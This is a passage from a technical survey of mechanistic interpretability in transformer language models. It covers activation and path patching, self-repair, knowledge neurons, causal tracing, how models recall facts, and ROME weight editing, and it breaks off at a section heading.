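Clamping the hand-picked cells, about 0.01% of the total, cut toxic completions by 47%, more than either existing method, but it also raised perplexity the most. Geva and colleagues stress that clamping makes toxic text less likely but does not eliminate it, and that nobody should use the method in practice without further work.

The result shows that the words a value promotes can be a useful guide to how the cell affects the model's text. The automatically chosen cells are a partial control. They raised perplexity more than half as much as the hand-picked cells did but reduced toxicity only about a fifth as much (a relative fall of 10%), so general disruption probably doesn't explain the main result. A better control would be to clamp ten cells that promote a coherent but irrelevant topic, such as food. If those also halved toxicity, the effect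 would come from changing the subject, and the "safe" meaning of the original cells would matter little.

The experiment leaves much of the memory account untested. A cell clamped to 3 adds the same vector at every position regardless of the text, so its key has no effect. The experiment also doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses these cells to avoid toxic language. Ablating them and checking whether toxicity rises would test that. It also remains unclear whether promotion is the mechanism, because the same values may also give toxic words low scores, and later layers may respond to the added vectors in ways that vocabulary projection misses.

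### Activation patching in both directions

Ablation removes everything a component contributes. If removing a layer stops a model from completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the layer might have supplied the city, but it might also have represented that the text is in English or that the next word is a place. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces an activation with one from a similar prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the procedure as follows:

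1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on one of them, the source, and save its activations.
3. Run it on the other, the destination, but overwrite one activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output moves toward the source prompt's answer.
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour they are studying "clean" and the other prompt "corrupted". Denoising copies a component's activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies them in the opposite direction to test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour.

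The two directions can give opposite answers. Take the prompt on which A and B are both active as the clean one, and suppose that on a corrupted prompt both are inactive while the stream below them gives the same logits as before. Noising A makes "coffee" the top token and noising B makes "tea" the top token, so each cell is necessary for "soup". But denoising A alone gives "tea" and denoising B alone gives "coffee", so neither cell is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to logic gates:

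| | Both components needed (AND) | Either component enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Noising one of them | breaks the behaviour | changes nothing |
| Denoising one of them | changes nothing | restores the behaviour |

Analysts who use only noising will miss components that have a backup, and those who use only denoising will miss components that work only together.

Sufficiency also has a narrow meaning here. If restoring a late cell's activation from the clean run restores the answer, the earlier layers may still have been essential, because the copied activation depends on everything they computed in that run.

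### Patching a single route

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a memory cell in the next layer responds to the combination and promotes "Prize". When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising shows that the head, the cell and both words are necessary. The cell is the only single component inside the network that is sufficient.

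Neither result shows whether "Peace" matters as an input to the head, the cell, or both. An ordinary patch can't separate these possibilities because it affects every later component that reads the changed vector. Path patching gives the changed vector to only one chosen component and the original to the others. In the example, restoring "Nobel" as an input to the head and "Peace" as an input to the cell is enough to bring back "Prize", so "Peace" matters as an input to the cell.

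Path patching can also show whether one component works through another. Suppose ablating either a head or a later cell changes the prediction. The head may affect the output only through the cell, or it may affect the output directly while the cell reads the head's contribution and strengthens or weakens it. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Patching only the direct path from the head to the output changes the prediction only in the second case.

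### How the corrupted prompt and the metric change the result

Patching can detect only components that respond to the difference between the original and corrupted prompts. If the original is "The Colosseum is in", using an Italian translation as the corrupted prompt would reveal the components that represent the language, and using "The Louvre is in" would reveal those that deal with the landmark. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would reveal those that select which fact about the landmark to recall. None of these experiments would detect a component that represents "the answer is a place".

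Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much such choices matter. One task used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". An earlier study had worked out which attention heads do this, so Zhang and Nanda could compare their results with a known circuit. The circuit includes three "name mover" heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and patched one head at a time, they found at most one of the three, whether they measured probability or logit difference. When they corrupted the first two names instead, nearly every version of the method found all three.

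Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of corrupting a word. One replaces it with a similar word, and the other adds random noise to its embedding. Noise disrupted more than the information they wanted to remove. On clean prompts, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the right name. After noise, they split it between the two names (26% and 21%), which didn't happen with word replacement. Noise also made one head that helps with the task appear to harm it. On factual prompts, the middle feed-forward layers appeared two to five times more important with noise than with word replacement. They recommend replacing words wherever possible, though they don't claim that results from noise are wrong.

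Patching several feed-forward layers together can also have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of patching each one separately. In one comparison, the joint effect peaked at 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum, depending on the number of layers. A strong result for a group of five layers therefore does not show that any one of them has a large effect.

The metric matters as much as the prompts. These are three measures of what happens when one restores only cell B on the corrupted prompt:

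| Measure | Corrupted run | With B restored | Clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "soup" minus logit of "tea" | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of "soup" | 30% | 26% | 58% |
| Top token | three-way tie | coffee | soup |

B more than restores the original behaviour on the first measure, does slight harm on the second, and produces a wrong answer on the third. The logit difference compares "soup" only with "tea", so it does not reflect the rise of "coffee".

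Zhang and Nanda nevertheless recommend the logit difference, because it is unaffected by components that raise all candidate answers equally and can detect components that work against the right one, which probability can miss. In their experiment, the corrupted model gave the original answer a probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. They counted a head as detected only if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of at least 2.7 points. Patching one head known to suppress the right name lowered the probability by 2.2 points, so only the logit difference detected that head.

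The logit difference can also be misleading, because corrupted models often strongly favour the wrong answer. A patch that damages the model can lower that answer's logit and so appear to restore the right one. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking both logits separately and comparing several metrics.

### Later layers that compensate for an ablation

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating a layer often changes how the rest of the network behaves, which violates an assumption of the method. They measured two effects of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect, measured by direct logit attribution, is how much the layer itself adds to the leading token's logit. The total effect is how far that logit falls when one ablates the layer and lets later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the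 total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of an input.

After an ablation, a later attention layer contributed more than before in some examples, as if compensating for the missing one. Late feed-forward layers that normally lower the leading token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues call the first response the Hydra effect, and researchers call both responses "self-repair".

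The two responses affect how accurately an ablation measures a head's contribution. In the earlier example of erasure, a head added 4 to the logit of "tea" while a feed-forward layer subtracted 3, so an ablation that lowers the logit by only 1 correctly measures the head's net contribution. But if another head adds 3 only after the ablation, the first head was contributing 4, and the ablation understates its role. An analyst can tell these cases apart by checking whether the later component was already subtracting in the unmodified run.

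Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. Self-repair occurred in every family, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later layers overcompensated, and the model predicted the next token better without the head.

Normalisation causes some of the repair without any other component responding. Removing a head's output usually makes the final vector shorter, so normalisation scales up what remains. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, of which a head contributes 0.5, and ablating the head makes the normalisation factor 2% smaller. The new logit is about $1.02 \times 9.5 = 9.69$, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate of 30% for the share due to normalisation, but they describe it in one place as a share of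 the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. The distortion occurred most consistently under zero ablation. For one head, zero ablation shortened the final vector on every token they examined, compared with 91% of tokens for resample ablation.

They also traced part of the repair to individual memory cells in the last feed-forward layer. In Llama-7B, a single one of that layer's 11,008 cells often made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect. Many of these cells had been lowering the right token's logit and lowered it less once the head was removed. The cells responsible differed between prompts. In a smaller model, no cell was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other cells in the layer also changed slightly, in ways that largely cancelled out.

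A layer can also cancel part of the previous layer's output when nothing has been ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream and reports an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 in five of seven model families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. At that similarity, if two contributions have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The pattern was absent early in training and developed later. Interventions showed that a layer corrects more when the previous layer writes more, so ablating a layer in these models also removes part of the next layer's contribution. The paper did not find the pattern in GPT-2, the model used in many of the classic experiments, although Rushing and Nanda did find individual compensating cells there.

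Self-repair makes ablation a less reliable measure of a component's importance, but still a useful one. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so ablation can still identify an important one even if later layers restore most of its effect. It is more likely to give the wrong result for components of borderline importance. They suggest reducing the problem by avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation factor fixed, or using path patching.

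It is unclear why models have this ability, since nobody ablates their layers in normal use. Dropout, the random deletion of activations during training, can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers may correct the errors that remain in the current prediction. A later head would then do an earlier head's job whenever the earlier head hadn't done it. They also note that some basic types of head don't seem to have backups, which is evidence against this as a general account.

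### Patching a direction instead of a cell

The swaps of "spider" and "ant" in Sonnet 4.5 changed only the part of the stream along particular directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as expected even if the model doesn't use that direction to represent the concept. The patch may instead activate a dormant pathway, which can affect the output but normally plays no part in the task.

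A two-dimensional example shows how. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks whether the text is about Paris or Rome, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second number strongly affects the output but is zero on both prompts. The Paris prompt gives $(1, 0)$ and the Rome prompt gives $(-1, 0)$. Patching either number alone from the Paris run into the Rome run has no effect on the output, and neither does patching both. Now patch only along the diagonal $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

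$$(-1, 0) + \big[(2, 0) \cdot u\big]\,u = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and the output changes. The patch used the first number, which carries the information about the city but doesn't affect the output, to change the second, which affects the output but carries no information about the city. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the diagonal represents the city.

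The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction whose patch changes the output most. In this example, the search would choose the misleading diagonal. Makelov and colleagues examine what further evidence would show that a direction is the right one, and they don't conclude that researchers should give up patching directions. In this example, patching the whole activation would expose the problem, because it has no effect while patching part of it does.

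Patching a single cell's coefficient avoids this particular error. If the coefficient is the same on both prompts, the patch changes nothing, and if no later component or logit depends on the cell's value, the change has no effect. Patching a direction that mixes many cells, such as one found by a trained search, can still produce this error.

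## How a model recalls a fact

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a language model should continue with "Paris". The subject of this fact is the Eiffel Tower, the relation is "is in the city of", and the answer is "Paris". Two positions matter most: "Tower", the last token of the subject, and "of", where the model makes its prediction. In a decoder-only model, the vector at "Tower" can't depend on later words, so it is the same whether the prompt is about the tower's city, architect or height. At "of", the model can use the whole prompt, but information about the tower can reach that position only through attention.

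"Paris" could therefore come from feed-forward cells at "Tower", from attention heads that carry information from "Tower" to "of", or from feed-forward cells at "of". The main accounts of recall disagree partly because researchers examined different places.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for individual memory cells that express a fact. They used BERT, which fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it, and they scored only the cells at the position of the blank. Let $\bar m_i$ be the coefficient of cell $i$ on a prompt, and let $P(m)$ be the probability of the right answer when one sets that coefficient to $m$. The cell's score is

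$$\text{Attr}_i = \bar m_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar m_i)}{\partial m_i}\, d\alpha$$

The formula raises the coefficient gradually from zero to its normal value and adds up the resulting changes in probability. Dai and colleagues used 20 steps. Measuring the gradient only at the normal value could miss an important cell, because once the model gives an answer a probability close to 1, small changes in the coefficient hardly affect that probability.

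As written, the formula changes only one cell, so the integral equals $P(\bar m_i) - P(0)$, which is how much the probability would fall if the cell were zero-ablated. In the earlier example with cells A and B, "soup" has a probability of 58% with both cells active and 26% with only one active, so each cell gets a score of 32 points. Yet the two cells together raise "soup" by only 28 points, from 30% to 58%. The scores measure how much the answer depends on each cell and don't split their combined effect between them.

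Dai and colleagues chose a fact's "knowledge neurons" in three steps:

1. They wrote the fact as several differently worded prompts, about nine on average.
2. For each prompt, they kept the cells that scored more than 20% of the highest score.
3. They kept the cells shared by more than 70% of the prompts, then adjusted this threshold for each relation until the average was between two and five cells per fact.

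This gave 4.13 cells per fact, out of about 37,000 in the model. The third step forces the number into that range, so it isn't evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts.

Setting these cells to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their coefficients raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues instead chose cells by the size of their coefficients, suppressing them lowered the probability by only 1.5%, so a strongly active cell often has little effect on the answer. But the 29% fall is only weak evidence that the chosen cells store the fact, because the method selects cells whose removal lowers the probability. The fall is also relative, so it would take "Paris" from 80% to about 57%, still well ahead of every other token.

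Dai and colleagues ran a more informative test on new text. They collected web passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and blanked out the answer. The knowledge neurons had an average coefficient of 0.485 on these passages, compared with 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the subject and had a random word blanked out. This comparison is flawed because only the first group had a blank where the answer belonged, so a neuron that simply helps BERT produce the word "Dublin" would pass. However, the neurons for Dublin being Ireland's capital were also much more active on sentences that called it the capital than on sentences that merely mentioned both places, so they seem to respond to the relation as well.

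Facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these cells on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none. Some knowledge neurons may therefore be for a type of answer, such as capital cities, rather than for one fact. Dai and colleagues found most knowledge neurons in the top layers, but they scored only the cells at the blank, so this result is little evidence of what happens earlier at "Tower".

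### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, examined every position. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell that the text is about the Eiffel Tower, and the probability of "Paris" drops.
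3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but reset one activation to its clean value.

An activation's indirect effect is the difference between the restored and the corrupted probability. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 80% in the clean run and 10% in the corrupted run. If restoring the vector at "Tower" in layer 15 raises the probability to 45%, the vector's indirect effect is 35 percentage points.

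Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. As expected, restoring a late vector at the last position recovered much of this loss, because the model is about to predict from that vector. Recovery also had an earlier peak at the subject's last token, where restoring the residual stream at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At this token, the effect of the feed-forward layers peaked at 6.6 points and the effect of attention at 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last position.

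They then tested whether the effect of restoring a vector depends on later feed-forward layers by repeating the restorations while keeping the feed-forward outputs for the subject's last token at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers now did almost nothing, while restoring one in the higher layers worked about as well as before. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead did not have this effect. This suggests that a low-layer vector identifies the Eiffel Tower, and that the middle feed-forward layers must process it before the model can use it to answer the question.

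Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle feed-forward layer takes in a representation of the subject and outputs properties of that subject it has memorised. In their account, these outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last position. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact equally well.

The peak at the subject's last token is good evidence of where the information becomes available, but the comparison between feed-forward layers and attention is less secure. Meng and colleagues found the pattern robust to different kinds of noise. Zhang and Nanda later found that the middle feed-forward layers look two to five times as important when noise is added to the subject as when the subject is replaced with another. Dividing the feed-forward figure of 6.6 points by those factors gives 1.3 to 3.3, which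 may be close to attention's 1.6. This calculation is rough, because replacing the subject might also lower the figure for attention.

### Enrichment and extraction

A restored vector at "Tower" doesn't show how the model gets from everything it knows about the tower to the one property the prompt asks for. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts each that the model answered correctly. They describe three steps:

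1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the vector at "Tower" with many properties of the Eiffel Tower.
2. Information about the relation reaches the last position.
3. Attention heads at the last position use the relation to extract the right property from the vector at "Tower".

Geva and colleagues tested the order of these events by blocking attention. To stop the last position from taking information from a given token, they set the attention score between them to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. They did this over windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in a single layer could still get through in the next. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers, so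 information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

Researchers measured enrichment by decoding the vector at the subject's last token with the logit lens and taking the top 50 tokens. They calculated the share of these that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%. The average of the subject's token embeddings scored only 4% in GPT-2, so most of the related words must have come from the layers. For "Iron Man", the decoded tokens included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark".

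When Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at this position to zero, the share of related words in layer 40 fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. Zeroing ten layers at once is drastic, though, and the comparison with attention only partly controls for this, because zeroing feed-forward layers may disrupt the model more.

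The measure of enrichment also counts loose associations as facts. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the decoded tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Together, these tokens indicate Southeast Asia but don't identify the country he led. Such results are evidence that early feed-forward layers add information about the subject, but not that they add each complete fact.

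For the third step, Geva and colleagues decoded the output of each attention layer at the last position. In 68.2% of the prompts, the top token of at least one attention output was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. When they blocked attention to the subject, the attention figure dropped to 30.2%. In the cases where attention produced the answer, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the decoded vector at the subject. The heads were therefore selecting "Paris" from among many candidates, instead of copying the top-ranked token.

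Attention heads may also store part of the fact. Geva and colleagues multiplied the heads' weights by the token embeddings to see which output tokens each head links to a given input token. For 30% of the extracted answers in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the answer was among the ten output tokens that some head linked most strongly to one of the subject's tokens. Such a head could produce "Paris" from "Eiffel" even if no feed-forward layer had written "Paris" at the subject's position. The test is approximate, because a head normally reads a vector that earlier layers have changed, not a raw embedding. But the result counts against the view that feed-forward layers store the facts and attention only moves them.

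### Several weak contributions that add up

*Summing Up the Facts* complicates the third step further. It examines mainly Pythia-2.8b, with a small hand-written set of facts, and finds that no single mechanism does the extraction. Several components each raise the logit of the right answer relative to the average token, and many of them raise wrong answers just as much. It distinguishes four groups:

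- Subject heads take information from the subject and promote its properties, whatever the question is. For the Eiffel Tower these could include "Paris", "France" and "iron".
- Relation heads take information from the relation and promote possible answers, whatever the subject is. Here they would promote "Rome" and "London" as well as "Paris".
- Mixed heads do both, and tend to favour the right answer.
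- Feed-forward layers at the last position also promote many possible answers to the relation, with no preference for the right one.

An invented set of contributions shows how this can produce the right answer:

| Component | "Paris" | "France" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Feed-forward layers | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
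| Total logit | 7 | 4 | 4.5 |

The subject heads score "France" highest, the relation heads score "Paris" and "Rome" equally, and the feed-forward layers score "Rome" slightly higher than the others. When these scores are added, "Paris" gets a probability of 88% among the three tokens, because it is the only one that is both a property of the tower and a city.

The study's evidence for subject heads includes "misfires", such as a head that promoted "basketball" when the prompt was about which country Michael Jordan is from. For relation heads, the researchers replaced the activations of the most important ones with activations from prompts about other subjects, and performance didn't fall on average. So these heads carry almost no information about the particular subject, at least in this model. Preliminary results suggested that this is less true of larger models.

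Activation patching often misses the role of the relation. If both prompts ask for a city, patching won't detect the components that promote cities in general, even though the model might answer "France" without them.

The additive account explains why silencing a few cells seldom changes an answer. It also gives the knowledge neurons a plausible role. Facts with the same relation would share cells that promote cities in general at the last position, and about 30% of Dai and colleagues' cells were shared between such facts. Arora and colleagues found a group of "say a capital" cells with this role in Llama 3.1 8B. But the four groups were identified mostly by direct logit attribution, so the account explains little about the feed-forward layers at "Tower", whose effect on the answer is almost entirely indirect.

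### An attempt to reverse-engineer the early lookup

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to find out how these early layers work, neuron by neuron. They chose a narrow task in which Pythia 2.8B had to predict whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football.

A name has to go through a non-linearity because its parts mean little separately. Suppose Michael Jordan and Adam Smith play basketball, while Michael Smith and Adam Jordan play baseball. A model that adds a score for the first name to a score for the surname can't give both basketball players positive scores and both baseball players negative ones. The two basketball scores have the same total as the two baseball scores, because each total includes every name once. The model needs cells that respond to combinations of first name and surname.

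The team concluded that early attention layers combine the parts of the name at its last token, and that the next few feed-forward layers look up the athlete. They extracted a sequence of five feed-forward layers that could do the lookup on its own with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes. After these layers, a fixed direction in the residual stream indicated the athlete's sport.

The researchers could not explain the lookup itself. It was spread across many neurons and several layers, and breaking the connections between the five layers damaged it, so the layers weren't just doing the same thing in parallel. The researchers felt they had fallen short of their main goal. They recommend treating the early layers as a lookup table that turns a name of several tokens into a single useful vector, and studying what that vector represents instead of how the model computes it.

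This negative result covers one type of fact with three possible answers. But we should expect it if training produces anything like Nichani and colleagues' construction, in which every cell stores a little of every fact. The link between a person's name and their sport is largely arbitrary, so there may be no intermediate steps to discover. Early feed-forward layers can then act as a memory that maps names to stored properties, even if we can't read its individual cells.

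### Whether such cells hold knowledge

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, object to calling any of this knowledge. They applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar, using sentences where BERT had to choose between the singular "this" or "that" and the plural "these" or "those", and it worked as well as it had on facts. One cell was important for the singular words and another for the plural ones. The plural cell turned up for every noun paired with "these" or "those" and never for the singular words. The grammar cells were in the same top layers as the fact cells.

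Suppressing the plural cell made other plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the cell tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a grammatical rule. Suppressing the cells reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", and that the final decision depends on the rest of the model.

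Niu and colleagues also test whether a model's outputs are consistent after an edit. A standard editing method changes a feed-forward layer's weights to replace one fact with another. After one such edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but its output still gave Rome as the capital of Italy. After another, its output recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" and a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues argue that real knowledge of a fact would apply in both directions and to synonyms.

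The failure to reverse a fact is weaker evidence than it seems, because a real memory of Canada's capital could also fail the test. *Summing Up the Facts* points out that a lookup from a subject to its property works in only one direction, and relates this to the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". The failure with synonyms is more serious, because it suggests that the edit attached to a particular wording and not to the idea of a sore tooth. But this result comes from an edit, and the model may store what it learned in training more evenly.

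The answers rarely changed, which is evidence against the claim that a handful of cells contain a fact. This is still compatible with storage in feed-forward layers, because if many components contribute to an answer, removing two of them should rarely reverse it. The grammar result is also compatible with the original key-value account, which always described cells as detecting patterns and promoting words. But it undermines the inference from "suppressing this cell makes 'Paris' less likely" to "this cell stores the location of the Eiffel Tower".

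### Whether the location depends on the question

If a few cells stored a fact, the same cells should matter however the question is worded. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each fact, they found the important cells for several wordings of the question. To get an overlap score, they divided the number of cells that appeared for more than one wording by the number that appeared at all. For example, if three wordings gave the cells {A, B, C}, {A, D, E} and {F, G, H}, only A is shared, so the score is 1/8.

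They called a fact inconsistent if its score was below a threshold. In Llama 3 8B, three versions of the method agreed that 77% of facts were inconsistent, compared with 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold, but nearly all the scores were low. In Llama 3 8B, inconsistent facts averaged 0.03, and even consistent ones averaged less than 0.2. All three versions build on integrated gradients, the technique behind Dai and colleagues' formula, so they could agree because they share its errors.

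Chen and colleagues supported this finding by setting the weights of the cells for one wording to zero and measuring how well this erased the fact. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, the erasure scored 0.34 on that wording and only 0.04 on the others. Erasing the cells for all the wordings together raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40, but also doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. So one could not delete the fact cleanly by removing a small set of cells.

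Chen and colleagues propose that important cells belong to a query instead of a fact, and that attention selects which cells to use. When they weakened the strongest attention scores, the cells for the current wording became less active, while the cells for other wordings and random cells changed little. We should expect roughly this result in any case, because information about the subject can reach the last position only through attention. The experiment can't establish their further conclusion that attention selects knowledge but does not store it, because weakening a head's attention also removes whatever the head's own weights would have contributed.

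The results may still be consistent with the model storing facts at the subject. If a prompt begins with "The Eiffel Tower", every cell at "Tower" has the same coefficient whatever question follows, because the model hasn't processed the question yet. Any difference between two such prompts must arise at later positions. Dai and colleagues scored cells where the model predicts the answer, and if Chen and colleagues did the same, they were measuring how the model produces a fact in a particular sentence. That can vary with the wording even if the lookup at "Tower" stays the same.

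*One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) argues that locating cells from a single prompt per fact may give inaccurate results, and recommends using several wordings in several languages. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) assumes that the same cells indicate a fact in a direct question and in one that requires reasoning. It uses their activity to measure whether the model recalled the fact. If Chen and colleagues are right, low activity in those cells could also mean that the model recalled the fact through different cells.

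### Whether other models recall facts in the same way

For the GPT-style models, I think the broad outline of the three-step account has the best support. Tracing and blocked attention both indicate that the model builds up information at the subject's last token and later moves it to the last position. The additive account replaces the single extraction in the last step with a sum. The athlete study makes it unlikely that individual cells at the subject will be interpretable. The evidence supports treating knowledge neurons as cells that influence whether the model expresses a fact in a given sentence, but not as the place where it stores the fact.

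How much feed-forward layers and attention each contribute to recall seems to depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) intervened on both parts in several model families. It confirms that early feed-forward layers are key to recall in GPT-style models. But in Qwen-based models, attention contributed more than the feed-forward layers.

This could mean Qwen models store more of their facts in attention weights. That is possible in principle, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models could store facts even without feed-forward layers. But early attention also combines the parts of a name, so disrupting it would prevent recall even if every fact were in the feed-forward layers. To tell these explanations apart, one could let attention assemble the name normally and then disrupt only what it adds afterwards.

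Researchers still regard how models store facts as an open question. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) write that earlier studies of pretrained models identified the crucial role of feed-forward layers, but that how these layers store facts is unclear. This is partly why they build fact-storing layers from scratch, so that they know exactly which facts the weights contain.

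## Editing feed-forward weights as a test of where facts are stored

Ablation and patching change a model's activations during a single run, whereas editing changes its weights and so affects every text it processes afterward. If a feed-forward layer stores the location of the Eiffel Tower, rewriting part of that layer should make the model place the tower in Rome, however the question is worded, and still place the Louvre in Paris. Meng and colleagues proposed such edits as a test of their account of recall, in which middle feed-forward layers look up a subject's properties at the subject's last token.

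A successful edit supports the claim that the edited layer stores the fact only if the same edit would fail in a layer that doesn't store it. Much of the later dispute is about whether the edit would fail there.

### The rank-one edit

The method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the second matrix, $W$, of one feed-forward layer. Column $i$ of $W$ is the value of cell $i$, and the layer's output is $W$ times the list of all the cells' coefficients. ROME treats $W$ as a linear associative memory, like the small matrix that mapped countries to capitals. In ROME, a "key" is the whole list of coefficients that a subject produces, and a "value" is the layer's whole output, so neither word refers to the weights of a single cell.

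To change the tower's city to Rome, ROME first computes the key $k_*$ for "Eiffel Tower". It runs the model on the name preceded by each of 50 short random texts and averages the coefficients at the name's last token. Averaging removes most of the influence of the preceding text.

Next comes the new value $v_*$. Gradient descent searches for an output $z$ that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the layer's own output at that token. With $x_j$ as the random texts, $p$ as the prompt about the tower's city and $o^*$ as the new answer, the search minimises

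$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

The first term rewards a high probability for "Rome". The second penalises any change in the model's predictions for a prompt $p'$ of the form "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes the Eiffel Tower as a tower. No weights have changed yet.

The last step is to alter $W$ so that it maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ and disturbs everything else as little as possible. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys already in the memory and the columns of $M_0$ their outputs. ROME solves

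$$\min_{\hat W} \lVert \hat W K_0 - M_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The derivation assumes that training has already made $W$ the best least-squares fit, which means $WK_0K_0^{\top} = M_0K_0^{\top}$. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$, a vector, changes this condition to $\hat W K_0K_0^{\top} = M_0K_0^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $K_0K_0^{\top}$, gives $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Requiring $\hat W k_* = v_*$ then fixes $\Lambda$, and the result is

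$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The vector $v_* - Wk_*$ is the desired change in the layer's output for this subject. The row vector $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$ determines how much of that change is added to each cell's value, and the denominator scales the update so that the output for the subject changes by exactly $v_* - Wk_*$. Nobody has a list of the model's real keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from the coefficients that Wikipedia text produces.

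A layer with two cells shows what $C$ does. Suppose $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the first cell has been much more active on ordinary text, and suppose the subject activates both cells equally, with $k_* = (1, 1)$. Then $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(0.25, 1)$ and the denominator is 1.25, so the first cell's value receives 20% of the change and the second cell's receives 80%. If a text activates only the first cell, and as strongly as the subject does, the layer's output for that text shifts by a fifth of the change. Splitting the change evenly would give the same output for the subject, but it would raise the squared error on existing keys from 0.8 times the squared length of the change to 1.25 times.

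The added matrix has rank one because it shifts every cell's value along the same direction, by different amounts. It doesn't change the first matrix, so each cell still responds to the same inputs. This is quite different from the idea that one cell holds one fact, and Meng and colleagues note that their view of the layer differs from the cell-by-cell view of Geva and colleagues.

### Reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects

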